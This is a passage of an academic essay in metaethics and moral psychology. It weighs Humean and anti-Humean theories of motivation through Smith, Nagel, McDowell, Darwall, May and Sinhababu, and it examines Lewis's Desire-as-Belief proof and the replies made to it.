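Smith's argument is about what a motivating reason is, so if it works, it holds for any being that acts for reasons, whatever its psychology. But P1 does not rule out such a being acquiring new desires just by reasoning from its beliefs.

Sinhababu's theory doesn't allow this, but he claims it only for human beings and thinks it is not a necessary truth. That limit fits his evidence, which is about how people feel when they deliberate. So neither philosopher has argued for a theory with the strength of Sinhababu's and the scope of Smith's, on which every possible agent must reason from its existing desires to reach new ones.

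### The puzzle of The Moral Problem

The difference between the two versions matters most for a puzzle that Smith sets out in *The Moral Problem*. Thirty years later, Smith still regards it as the central problem of metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. The puzzle consists of three claims that all seem plausible.

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact. Philosophers call this cognitivism.
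2. If someone judges that it is right to do something, then, other things being equal, she has some motivation to do it. This is a form of moral internalism.
3. Motivation requires a desire and a belief about means, and these are distinct, so that having a given belief never guarantees having a given desire. This is the Humean theory.

The first two claims together imply that certain beliefs bring motivation with them. The third implies that motivation always involves a desire and that no belief guarantees a desire. So it seems at least one of the three must be false.

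In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Smith sorts philosophers by the claim they give up. A. J. Ayer and R. M. Hare deny that moral judgements are beliefs, so they have to explain why we argue about them as if they could be true or false. John McDowell and Mark Platts reject the Humean theory. Philippa Foot and Peter Railton reject internalism. They think moral education gives many people a desire to do what they believe is right, but that this desire isn't part of the judgement.

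Foot supports this with a comparison to etiquette. If someone writes to you in the third person, you should, as a matter of etiquette, reply in the third person, even if doing so serves no interest or desire of yours. But you can know the rule without wanting to follow it, and nobody thinks you are irrational if you don't. Foot asks why moral rules should be any different.

Smith replies that we deliberate about which option is desirable in order to choose it, and he finds it hard to see how this could work if a person could agree that an option was desirable and then say, "so what?" Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't help, because we would then have to ask how that desire is connected to her deliberating. He accepts that someone who is exhausted, depressed or in despair may judge an option desirable without being motivated to choose it. His considered version of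 internalism is that a person who judges an act to be right either has a motivating reason to do it or is irrational. Foot's comparison still has some force, since Smith has to show that moral judgements are more like judgements about what is desirable than like judgements about etiquette.

Smith wants to keep all three claims. He takes the belief that an act is right to be a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational, which he thought at the time would be the same for everyone. A rational person who believes she would have a certain desire if she were fully rational will come to have it. An irrational person may have the belief without the desire, so the two remain distinct, as the Humean theory requires.

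This solution works only with P1, because it requires a belief to produce a desire without another desire among the premises. Sinhababu suggests that critics might accuse Smith of solving the puzzle by using too weak a version of the Humean theory. If "Desire Out? Desire In!" is added, the theory is inconsistent with the combination of cognitivism and internalism, so a Humean has to give up one of them.

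A Humean theory that is true only of human beings would still refute the combination of cognitivism and internalism, because those two views are supposed to be true of the moral judgements that people actually make. Sinhababu allows, however, that there could be nonhuman agents whose moral judgements are beliefs and motivate them without any desire.

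## The case that beliefs can motivate by themselves

Anti-Humeans about motivation think that human beings are already agents of this kind, at least sometimes. Some, following Thomas Nagel, accept that there is a desire behind every action but think that a belief can be the source of that desire. Others think that a belief, or a way of seeing a situation, can move a person without any separate desire.

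### Desires that come from reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we have for a reason. May's *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (2013) gives the example of wanting a painkiller because you believe it will relieve your headache. A sudden urge to touch someone's elbow would be unmotivated. Humeans accept the distinction but think, contrary to Nagel, that every motivated desire can be traced back to an unmotivated one, as the wish for the pill can be traced to the wish to be rid of the headache.

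Suppose you don't want any milk this evening, but you know that you will want some at breakfast and won't feel like going out for it then, so you go to the shop now. A Humean will say that you must have a present desire that your future wants be satisfied. Nagel agrees that you have this desire, but he thinks we can say so only because you are acting for the sake of tomorrow. On his view, your belief about tomorrow explains both the desire and your going to the shop. He calls the desire "only a logically necessary condition" of your acting on the belief, which needn't be one of the causes.

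Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks this is a bad argument that has misled many good philosophers. If John is a son, he must have or have had parents, but nobody concludes that his parents had no part in producing him. Similarly, even if acting for the sake of tomorrow entails having a desire about tomorrow, that desire may still help send you to the shop. Pigden seems right that Nagel hasn't shown that such desires play no part in causing action. Pigden also considers whether Nagel only meant to stop Humeans from inferring that a desire is the source of every action merely because one is always present. That inference does look bad, since the presence of a desire leaves open what produced the desire.

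Another of Nagel's arguments starts from a case that Humeans regard as easy, in which a thirsty man puts a coin in a vending machine. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* quotes Nagel's remark that it can seem mysterious how thirst could make anyone do this, as opposed to making him drink. The man also believes that the coin will get him a drink, but something still has to connect the thirst and the belief with the action. We can imagine a creature in whom the same thirst and belief produced quite different behaviour. Adding a desire to take the means to his ends doesn't obviously help, because we would then need to connect that desire with putting in the coin.

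Nagel compares this with a puzzle about logic. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding a new premise, that the conclusion follows from the premises so far, and the tortoise accepts each one but still won't draw the conclusion. Many philosophers conclude that drawing an inference can't just be a matter of having one more belief. Nagel thinks that acting on a reason can't always be a matter of having one more desire either. If reason can lead the man from wanting a drink to inserting a coin, perhaps it can also lead you from a belief about tomorrow to going to the shop.

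Finlay replies on the Humean side that there is no gap to fill, because wanting something partly consists in being motivated towards whatever you believe will bring it about. A man who believed the coin would get him a drink but had no tendency at all to use it wouldn't really want the drink. This explains the vending machine case well. It also makes Millgram's persimmon case impossible, at least if the person has no inclination at all to fetch the fruit, and not everyone will accept that.

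Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, asks instead which steps from one state of mind to another are reasonable. The step from believing that it is raining to taking an umbrella is reasonable only given other things, such as wanting to stay dry. But if you believe that you ought to do something because reason requires it, Gibbons thinks the step to doing it is reasonable without a desire. If he is right, it would be surprising if nobody ever took that step. A Humean like Sinhababu, whose theory is about human psychology, can agree that the step would be reasonable and still say that a desire is at work when people take it.

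### The charge that the theory is trivial

Humeans can say that Schueler's reluctant committee member wants, in a broad sense, to go to his meeting. Anti-Humeans such as Schueler, Darwall, T. M. Scanlon and John McDowell suspect that Humeans use "desire" so broadly that their theory is trivially true, and then claim to have established a more interesting theory that may well be false. Gibbons makes this point against Smith, writing that if an action counts as intentional only when a desire causes it, the theory is that "reasons that involve desires involve desires".

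Pigden's account of desire shows how a Humean can avoid this. He thinks a desire for some outcome underlies a set of dispositions. If you want there to be milk at breakfast, you will go to the shop if you think that will get you some, but you will also accept a spare carton from a neighbour and try to stop your flatmate finishing the milk. Someone might go to the shop because it will get her milk, yet have no tendency to do anything else she believes would get her milk. Pigden would say that she lacks the desire. He finds her very odd, and perhaps deeply irrational, but conceivable. So the claim that people who act always have desires in his sense is substantive, and Sinhababu's version is more substantive still because of his claims about pleasure and attention.

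This answers the charge of triviality, but not Nagel's argument. A desire that came entirely from a belief could have all the same effects once it existed. You would accept the neighbour's carton whether your concern for tomorrow was there all along or your belief about breakfast had just produced it.

Part of the disagreement may only be about words. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) points out that Smith and his critic Jonathan Dancy mean different things by "motivating reason", so the two can often agree. Darwall still thinks that Humeans give too little attention to the difference between having a goal and taking something to be a reason. Quinn's compulsive man, who turns on every radio he finds, has a goal in Smith's sense, but he sees no reason to have the radios on.

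### McDowell on seeing what to do

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) defends a more radical view, which he traces to Aristotle. He thinks a kind person has something like a perceptual capacity to recognize what situations require. When she sees that a situation calls for kindness, that is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation, her action wouldn't show kindness. So McDowell thinks that what she sees explains what she does, without an added desire.

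The obvious objection is that somebody else could see exactly what she sees and do nothing, so something more must move her. McDowell replies that the person who does nothing doesn't see the situation in quite the same way, because a desire to do something else clouds his view.

McDowell's view depends on an unusual idea of virtue. Two soldiers might both stay at their posts under fire. One has to overcome a strong inclination to run. The other knows how great the danger is and cares about his life, but in this situation he doesn't regard the danger as a reason to leave. On McDowell's view, only the second soldier is courageous, and the first merely has self-control. For the courageous soldier, the need to stay "silences" the danger as a reason to leave, rather than outweighing it. McDowell allows that people often judge one option to be better and choose another, even when they see their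 situation clearly. But he finds it hard to understand how a consideration could be silenced for someone and still tempt him.

A Humean will want to divide the virtuous person's perception into a plain belief and a desire. Suppose a woman misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. She knows that her friend is in trouble, and she cares about her friends. McDowell grants, for the sake of argument, that this belief and desire make sense of what she does. But they would make equally good sense of it if she thought she ought to be doing something else. To understand her action as virtuous, we have to understand why her friend's trouble struck her as the fact that mattered.

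The Humean might add a more general desire, such as a desire to live in a certain way. McDowell replies that nobody can state what this desire is for, because any set of rules for living well will sometimes give results that strike even its author as wrong. We can explain what the woman wants only by describing how she would see one situation after another, so we can't identify the desire independently and then use it to explain how she sees things.

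In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) discusses McDowell's claim that the virtuous person's motivation isn't like hunger. He compares a hungry person looking at ripe strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian who has broken his leg.

- The hungry person's attention goes to the strawberries and how to buy them, and the kind person's goes to the injured man and how to call an ambulance. Neither notices whether birds are singing.
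- A slow queue frustrates the hungry person, and a phone with no signal frustrates the kind one. Someone who is full, or callous, doesn't mind.
- The hungry person wants the strawberries more if she can see how red they are, and the kind person is more anxious to help if she can hear the man moaning.

But if the injured man turned out to be an actor, the kind person would be relieved, while the hungry person would be disappointed to find that the strawberries were plastic. Sinhababu says they react differently because kindness involves an aversion to suffering and hunger involves a positive desire for food.

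Sinhababu also thinks desires can be as hard to put into rules as virtue is. Few people could write rules that correctly rank others by how attractive they find them, but nobody doubts that attraction involves desire. He thinks silencing works much like the way we often stop weighing things we know we won't pursue. Someone who has bought an expensive plane ticket for Thursday, for example, may be sorry to miss a party on Friday without ever considering whether to stay for it.

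I think the comparison with attraction is McDowell's weak point, since it suggests that a desire can be real and have effects even if nobody can describe it without mentioning particular cases. He also needs independent evidence that a person's view is clouded. If the only evidence is that the person didn't act, his claim that a clear view always leads to action is as irrefutable, and as empty, as the claim that whatever moves us is a desire. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) still defends his view that moral reasons don't depend on a person's desires.

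### Besires

In McDowell's account, seeing that a friend's trouble is what matters is a kind of knowledge, but it is also "essentially practical". This makes it close to a besire, a state with both directions of fit, which Smith considers incoherent. Besires would explain why moral judgement and motivation so often go together. They would also let someone hold that moral judgements are true or false without finding a separate desire for each one.

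In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy extends Nagel's argument about the milk to every case, so that no desire ever has an independent role in producing action. He calls this the pure theory. Pigden notes that Dancy admits he offers no explicit argument for it, and that he relies on Nagel's passage and on the theory's being neater than Nagel's mixture of motivated and unmotivated desires. That isn't much support for a theory on which even hunger has no independent role in producing action.

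The usual objection to besires comes from depression. A woman may still believe that she should visit her sister but lose all motivation to go. If the belief and the motivation were one state, it is hard to see how she could lose only the motivation. A defender could reply that she no longer really judges that she should go, or that a besire can sometimes fail to motivate, yet need no help from a desire when it does motivate. The first reply seems false of many depressed people, who may blame themselves severely for what they aren't doing. The second is more plausible, but a besire that sometimes fails to motivate is hard to distinguish from a belief that sometimes produces a desire.

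May thinks anti-Humeans don't need besires. On his own view, which he calls rationalism, beliefs and desires are distinct and every intentional action involves a desire. He disagrees with Humeans only in thinking that a belief about what one ought to do sometimes produces a desire, and makes sense of it, without serving a desire the person already had.

### Acting from duty

Some anti-Humeans appeal to what it is like to act from a sense of duty. For example, a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow turns down a party to mark them, saying that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. If a desire to keep promises simply outweighed a desire for fun, we might expect the two motives to feel alike, but they don't.

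Sinhababu explains the difference by distinguishing positive desires from aversions. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party, so the thought of it excites him and missing it disappoints him. An aversion to breaking his promise keeps him at his desk. Aversions produce anxiety and relief, which is how people tend to feel about their obligations. The teacher may instead mark the papers calmly, without ever seriously considering the party. Sinhababu's explanation for this is that "obligation" is an abstract idea that brings few vivid images with it, and that a reliable person doesn't dwell on what would happen if he failed. The aversion would feel much more violent if he pictured his students' disappointed faces.

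Sinhababu says something similar about Scanlon's example of having to tell a friend unwelcome news. The person has no positive desire to tell him, but she may be more averse to his not knowing than to upsetting him.

An anti-Humean could reply that a belief about duty produces these feelings directly. Sinhababu answers that his explanation is simpler. Someone sitting in a garden might move away because there are bees around him. He is anxious, not disappointed, and he isn't acting on a moral belief. So everybody needs aversions to explain some actions, and if aversions can also explain acting from duty, we don't need another source of motivation. This is a good argument if the Humean explanation fits all the cases equally well, and the most important test of that is a case of Darwall's.

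### Roberta and the textile workers

In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Darwall describes Roberta, who grew up comfortably in a small town. She was vaguely aware of poverty and suffering but saw no connection between them and her own life. At university she watches a film about textile workers in the southern United States. The workers suffer from brown lung disease and low wages, and their employers have used violence to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggests boycotting one particularly bad company, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets.

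Darwall thinks Roberta need not have had any earlier desire that explains her decision. She became vividly aware of the workers' suffering, took it to be a reason to help, and was motivated. She may have wanted to help after the film, but on his view this desire came from her seeing the reason.

Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock and dismay are evidence that she wanted other people not to suffer even before she saw the film. People feel this way when they learn that something they care about is going worse than they thought. Her upbringing had given her too rosy a picture of how other people live, so the film came as bad news.

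Darwall anticipates the suggestion that Roberta already had a relevant desire before the film, and gives two reasons against it. The first is that she doesn't treat the film as an opportunity to satisfy such a desire. Sinhababu agrees, but says that people who care about suffering want it not to happen, so news of it upsets them. They don't usually want to be the ones who relieve it, and would be happy for somebody else to end it. Darwall's second reason is that people tend to think about what they desire, and Roberta hardly thought about suffering before the film. Sinhababu replies that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but doesn't think about it most days because he believes she is safe. A bad dream would be enough to bring it to mind. In the same way, Roberta's desire could have lain dormant until the film gave her vivid images of suffering.

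Sinhababu adds a contrasting character, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. Pinkerton sees the same film, imagines the workers' lives just as vividly, and looks for a summer job as a strike-breaker. Sinhababu concludes that imagination moves people only through desires they already have.

May thinks that Sinhababu's reply depends too much on the details of Darwall's story, so he changes the case. In his version, Roberta comes to believe after the film that she has a moral obligation to help, and this belief is part of what causes her to help. A general desire that people not suffer may fit this story, but people act on moral beliefs about all sorts of things. May thinks that to cover every case, Humeans will probably have to say that she already had a desire to do whatever turned out to be right.

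May argues that we don't normally explain people's actions this way. When Charlie Crist, as governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison, he said he had decided to do it because he thought it was the right thing to do. May takes remarks like this at face value. As a rough check on how common they are, he searched the internet and found about 17.7 million results for phrases such as "because she thought it was the right thing to do" and 17.8 million for "because it was the right thing to do", compared with about 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". May concludes that Humeans have the burden of showing that there is a hidden desire in all these cases.

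The numbers are weak evidence. People also explain that they took an umbrella because it was raining, and hardly anyone adds that they wanted to stay dry, but everyone agrees that the desire was there. May argues more convincingly that believing an action is right does seem to show what the person saw in it, whereas believing it is raining doesn't by itself show what was attractive about taking an umbrella.

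For this reason May rejects James Lenman's claim that Roberta's desire would make no sense if a moral belief produced it without help from an earlier desire. Lenman compares it to Nagel's example of someone who learns that there is no parsley on the moon and comes to want to put some there. That desire is baffling, but hardly anyone is baffled by a person who helps because she thinks she should.

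May also doubts Sinhababu's appeal to simplicity. Psychologists have found more and more kinds of memory, such as episodic and procedural memory, so we shouldn't assume that motivation has only one source. And rationalism adds only a new way for a belief to lead to a desire, not a new kind of mental state. Sinhababu can reply that this is still an addition, and that nobody should make it unless some case requires it. If the two explanations of Roberta are equally good, I think he has a slight advantage. May thinks they aren't, because the Humean has to attribute to her a desire for which the story provides no other evidence.

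### Evidence from brain damage

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down in the front of the brain, might show what happens when people hold moral beliefs without being motivated by them. Greene and Haidt (2002), in *How (and where) does moral judgment work?*, describe the most famous of these patients, the nineteenth-century railway foreman Phineas Gage. An explosion sent an iron rod through the front of his brain, and he lost his sound judgement but little else. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied modern patients with similar damage, including a man known as EVR. They think such patients can't properly use the bodily feelings that normally mark some options as good and others as bad.

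The evidence comes from two kinds of test. These patients typically score well on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning, in which people discuss hypothetical dilemmas and explain their answers. In other experiments, they look at emotionally charged material, and their skin conductance, which rises when a person is emotionally aroused, responds unusually weakly. All six patients in one group had impaired skin responses, although their intelligence scores were in the normal range.

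Roskies (2003) argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* that these patients have normal moral beliefs but aren't inclined to act on them. She calls them "walking counterexamples" to moral internalism, and thinks any version of internalism strong enough to be interesting is false of them. Smith's version may survive, since he says only that someone who makes a moral judgement is either motivated or irrational, and he could call the patients irrational. But his version may then be one of those Roskies considers too weak to matter.

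Internalists can reply, as Michael Cholbi does, that the patients don't really make moral judgements. Roskies (2006) answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that, given what Cholbi himself accepts, he can't explain the patients' behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine object that the tests are of the wrong kind, because internalism is about a person who judges, in an actual situation, that she herself ought to do something now. A patient who reasons well about a stranger in a made-up dilemma may still fail to make such judgements about his own life.

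I think Kennett and Fine's objection is serious. Skin conductance has a similar limitation, since it measures arousal rather than motivation, and a person can be calmly determined to do something. The patients' moral judgements may not be entirely normal either. Those with damage on both sides of the brain are more likely than other people to approve of pushing one man in front of a trolley to save five.

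Even if Roskies is right, the patients are a problem for only some anti-Humeans. They are strong evidence against besires that always motivate, and McDowell would have to say that brain damage had clouded the patients' view of what to do. They aren't evidence against Nagel, Darwall or May, who think only that moral beliefs sometimes produce desires. The damage may have broken the process that normally leads from the belief to the desire. A Humean would say instead that the damage had weakened the desires that the patients' moral beliefs need in order to motivate them.

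Timothy Schroeder uses a different part of neuroscience to support the Humean side. May's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), summarises Schroeder's case. The brain's reward system is involved in pleasure and in learning from reward, so it seems to be where our basic desires are, and it also appears to be essential for normal motivation. Some actions bypass it, but these are things like habitual movements and the tics of Tourette syndrome, which are not plausible examples of acting on a moral belief.

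Schroeder also discusses Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that supply dopamine to the areas that select and start movements. Patients can find it hard to begin an action that they believe they should perform, which suggests that belief isn't enough to produce movement when the dopamine supply fails. But many of these patients also want very much to move, so desire isn't enough either, and the disease is weak evidence about which of the two motivates healthy people.

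### Which came first

May accepts most of this for the sake of argument and points out that it settles little. If desires are in the reward system, and the reward system is active before every normal action, then a desire comes before every normal action, as he and Darwall already believe. They disagree with Humeans about what happened earlier, when the person formed the belief that she ought to act. May thinks Roberta's belief that she ought to help gave her the desire to help, and she then handed out the leaflets. Humeans think she had some relevant desire before she had the belief. A brain scan taken as she picked up the leaflets would look the same in either case.

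So the useful evidence would be about Roberta before the film. If she already cared about suffering, then on Sinhababu's theory a crying child should have upset her, and she should have been glad to hear that a famine had ended. Among people like her, the film should more strongly motivate those who had shown more of this concern beforehand. Comparing her with Pinkerton doesn't help, because he wants different things and presumably also doesn't come to believe that he ought to help. A better comparison would be between two people who both come to believe they ought to help, only one of whom cared about suffering beforehand.

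If both of them were moved to help, a Humean could still say that the other one had a dormant desire to do whatever is right. May thinks she might have had only a disposition to start wanting to do things once she believed them to be right, and he argues that such a disposition isn't a desire because it doesn't represent any goal. We can use Sinhababu's account of desire to tell the difference. Someone who wants to do what is right should be uncomfortable when she remembers having done wrong, and pleased to learn that a choice she had worried about was right. Someone with only the disposition would have no such feelings until a particular moral belief led her to want something. If she came to believe that she ought to help the workers, and then helped them, Sinhababu's theory would be false of her. Such a person would be difficult to find, since most people have felt guilty about something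 long before they are old enough to take part in a study like this.

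## Lewis's proof against treating desires as beliefs about the good

Lewis thought he could refute one kind of anti-Humean view of motivation using only the mathematics of rational belief and preference, without evidence about what people feel. He published a proof in 1988 and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* in 1996.

Lewis's anti-Humean opponent describes a philosophy department that must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that, all things considered, it would be good for Meane to get the job. So a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, bringing enthusiasm and pleasure, while others are cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate was cold.

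Lewis uses "desire" for every state that moves people. An anti-Humean who accepts this usage can't say that people act without desires, but she can still say that some desires are beliefs or, more cautiously, that nobody can believe something to be good without desiring it.

### The Desire-as-Belief thesis

Beliefs and desires both come in degrees, so Lewis states this view in numbers. For any claim A, let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the claim that A is good. If A is the claim that Meane gets the job, Å is the claim that it would be good for Meane to get it. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, every rational agent satisfies

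V(A) = P(Å)

where V(A) is how strongly she desires that A be true and P(Å) is how confident she is that A is good. If she is 70 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7.

Adrian Piper complains in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* that Lewis cites no philosopher who holds this view, and that it has little plausibility. A man can sincerely believe that it would be good to trade in his 1956 Volkswagen and still want to keep it forever. This would refute the thesis if it were about ordinary people. But Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read it as a claim about rational agents only, since otherwise nobody would need a proof to reject it. On that reading, the man with the Volkswagen may just be less than ideally rational.

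### Credence and expected value

Credence is degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Before someone rolls a fair die, your credence in a six should be 1/6. Your conditional credence in a six, given that the number is even, should be 1/3, because six is one of three even numbers. In general,

P(X given Y) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(Y)

which in this case is 1/6 divided by 1/2. If you learn that the number is even, and nothing else, your new credence in a six should be your old conditional credence, 1/3. Changing your credences in this way is called conditioning. Bayesians, who hold the most widely accepted theory of rational degrees of belief, think it is the right way to respond to evidence.

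Lewis measures desire with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V(A) is a weighted average. Suppose you care only about whether Meane will teach well. On a scale from 0 to 1, you give a value of 0.9 to Meane getting the job and teaching well, and 0.1 to Meane getting the job and teaching badly. Your credence that Meane would teach well is 0.3. But given that Meane gets the job it is 0.5, because you know that the committee will look at reports on Meane's teaching. The theory uses the second number:

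V(A) = (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.5

Philosophers call this evidential expected value. Getting the job wouldn't make Meane a better teacher, but it would be evidence that Meane is one, and the average takes this into account.

### The contradiction

Suppose you learn only that Meane has got the job. Your credence that Meane will teach well rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But you had already used 0.5 to calculate V(A), so V(A) stays the same. More generally, learning A never changes V(A), because V(A) is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given A, and learning A leaves those probabilities unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.

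If the thesis is true, it must hold both before and after a rational agent learns something. Before you learn A, V(A) equals P(Å). Afterwards, V(A) equals your new credence in Å, which is P(Å given A). Since V(A) hasn't changed,

P(Å) = P(Å given A)

So A and Å have to be independent, meaning that learning A can't change how confident you are that A is good. In *Doing What Is Best*, Christian Piller describes this as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, and gives a case that seems to refute it. John comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and when he is in a good mood the party goes well. If he arrives, that is evidence that his arrival is good.

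Lewis doesn't need examples like this, because he can show that independence won't last even for someone who starts with it. Suppose you are completely unsure whether Meane will get the job (A) and whether that would be good (Å), and you treat the two questions as unrelated. You then give each of the four possibilities a credence of 1/4. Now a reliable colleague who knows the facts tells you that A or Å is true, or both. This eliminates one possibility and leaves the other three equally likely.

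| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first P(Å) is 1/2 and P(Å given A) is also 1/2, so independence holds. Afterwards P(Å) is 2/3, because Å is true in two of the three remaining possibilities. But P(Å given A) is still 1/2, because Meane gets the job in two of the remaining possibilities and it is good in one of them. Independence now fails, so the thesis can't hold both at this point and after you then learn A.

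One piece of news is enough to show the problem. Your colleague hasn't ruled out any of the ways Meane could get the job, or made any of them more likely relative to the others, so V(A) is still 1/2. You are now more confident that it would be good if Meane got the job, but you don't want it any more than you did before.

Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the proof works whenever all four possibilities have some credence, equal or not, and that a thesis that was true only when one of them had none would hardly be worth defending. Replacing the thesis's strict equality with approximate equality doesn't help. Suppose A and Å are independent and your credence in each is 0.1. After you learn "A or Å", P(Å) rises to about 0.53, while P(Å given A) stays at 0.1. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) also show, in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*,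 that the thesis forces people to be either opinionated or indifferent.

Lewis proved in 1988 that, if desires are beliefs about the good, no piece of evidence can change both how likely someone thinks a thing is and how much she wants it. But in a more natural example, one discovery changes both. Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and then finds out that Stanley isn't one. Frederic now thinks it more likely that the pirates will be angry with Stanley. He also thinks it more likely that their anger would be good, since Stanley deserves it, and so he wants it more. This seems a perfectly reasonable response to the discovery.

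### Desire as expected goodness

So far the thesis treats things as simply good or not good. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is enough to refute it, whether or not Lewis's proof works. Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so according to the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1, the top of the scale. But you would find it about twice as desirable to save both of them, and the scale doesn't go that high. For both desires to fit on it, you would have to be only about 50 per cent confident that saving Ann would be good. If six friends had fallen in, your confidence that it would be good to save any one of them could be no higher than one in six.

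We could allow for degrees of goodness by giving more weight to the possibility that A is very good than to the possibility that it is slightly good. Lewis extended his 1988 proof to cover a thesis of this kind. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, makes a different proposal, that a rational person desires A to the degree that she expects the world to be good if A is true:

V(A) = the sum, over each degree of goodness g, of g × P(the world is good to degree g, given A)

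Suppose the world would be good to degree 0 if both friends drowned, 0.5 if only one survived and 1 if both survived. You would then desire to degree 0.5 that only Ann survive, while being certain that this would be better than both drowning.

Broome's formula escapes the proof because every credence in it is conditional on A. In the table above, learning "A or Å" raised your credence in Å through a possibility in which Meane doesn't get the job, and that possibility has no effect on Broome's formula. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's rule for calculating V if the value of each complete possible world is its degree of goodness. In that case the formula can't conflict with the decision theory that Lewis used, although we will see that they think it needs one adjustment.

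This is the most secure of the replies, but it may give the anti-Humean less than she wanted. Williams notes that in Broome's version only judgements about complete outcomes have to motivate people. An anti-Humean might also want to claim that believing it would be good to give this money to charity motivates someone to give it. Broome can say that the desire to give results from beliefs about what would happen and how good it would be. But the strength of that desire doesn't match the person's credence in any single claim about giving.

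Broome also thinks Humeans should accept his formula. In his view, the two sides disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think this ultimately depends on what people desire, and anti-Humeans think it doesn't. If he is right, no proof about the formula could settle the dispute.

### Causal decision theory

Some things are evidence for a good outcome without causing it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing a smaller sum. Someone who is very good at predicting choices has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would leave the open one. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that you will be rich, but it can't affect what is already inside. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes because they judge each choice by what it would cause.

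Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. V(A) is then a weighted average over what would happen if A were made true, with weights that need not equal credences conditional on A. Learning A can therefore change V(A), so Lewis can't derive independence.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which action to choose, but he thought evidential value was the right measure of how desirable something is. Williams offers some support for this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. Suppose you wake up the day after choosing and have forgotten which choice you made. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took only the closed box.

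Williams thinks Lewis's proof still applies even if desire is causal. Suppose a person is certain how everything depends causally on everything else. In one standard version of causal decision theory, her causal weights equal her conditional credences, so the proof applies to her unchanged. Williams finds one version that does escape the proof, which calculates the weights from claims about what would have happened, but he argues that its recommendations are terrible. In his example, the devil offers you a game with a long series of coin flips. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one. On some theories of such claims, it is true that the coins wouldn't all land heads if you played. This version of causal decision theory would then give no weight to hell and recommend playing for the extra sweet.

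Williams's example depends on particular theories about what would have happened, which someone could reject. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the example of Ann and Bob raises the same problem for a causal version of the simple thesis, because causing both to be rescued is about twice as valuable as causing one to be rescued. An anti-Humean would therefore need degrees of goodness as well, and Broome's formula already includes them without changing the theory of desire.

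### Goodness that depends on the agent

In the proof, Å is the same claim before and after you learn something. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that which claim it is could depend on your state of mind. G. E. Moore discussed a view on which calling a thing good means that you approve of it. On this view, what "good" picks out depends partly on the speaker's attitudes, much as what "here" picks out depends on where the speaker is. If so, Å may become a different claim when your credences change, and your credence in it may still match V(A).

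Lewis had considered this reply and called it "too easy". If we can choose a new Å for each state of mind, we need only find some claim in which the person's credence happens to equal V(A). Hájek and Pettit agree that this would be trivial if nothing else were said about Å, so they look for a reason why Å should depend on the agent.

They find one in a common view about which actions are right. On this view, the right option for a person is the one with the most expected goodness according to her own credences. Suppose a doctor judges a treatment right because, on her evidence, it is the most likely to work. A new test result changes the expectations that settle which treatment is right for her, but goodness itself doesn't have to change or depend on her approval. This is much more plausible than Moore's case. If "good" just reported the speaker's approval, someone who called honesty good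 and someone who denied it wouldn't be contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that the disagreement could still suggest that one of the two people had formed an attitude badly, but this seems to leave out what the two are disagreeing about.

The escape works mathematically, but it changes what the belief is about. When Roberta comes to think she should help the textile workers, she is thinking about them, not her own credences. Hájek and Pettit accept that Hume was probably denying a link between desires and beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on those desires, and they say Lewis's results can be seen as supporting this core Humean position.

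### Whether learning A changes how much you want it

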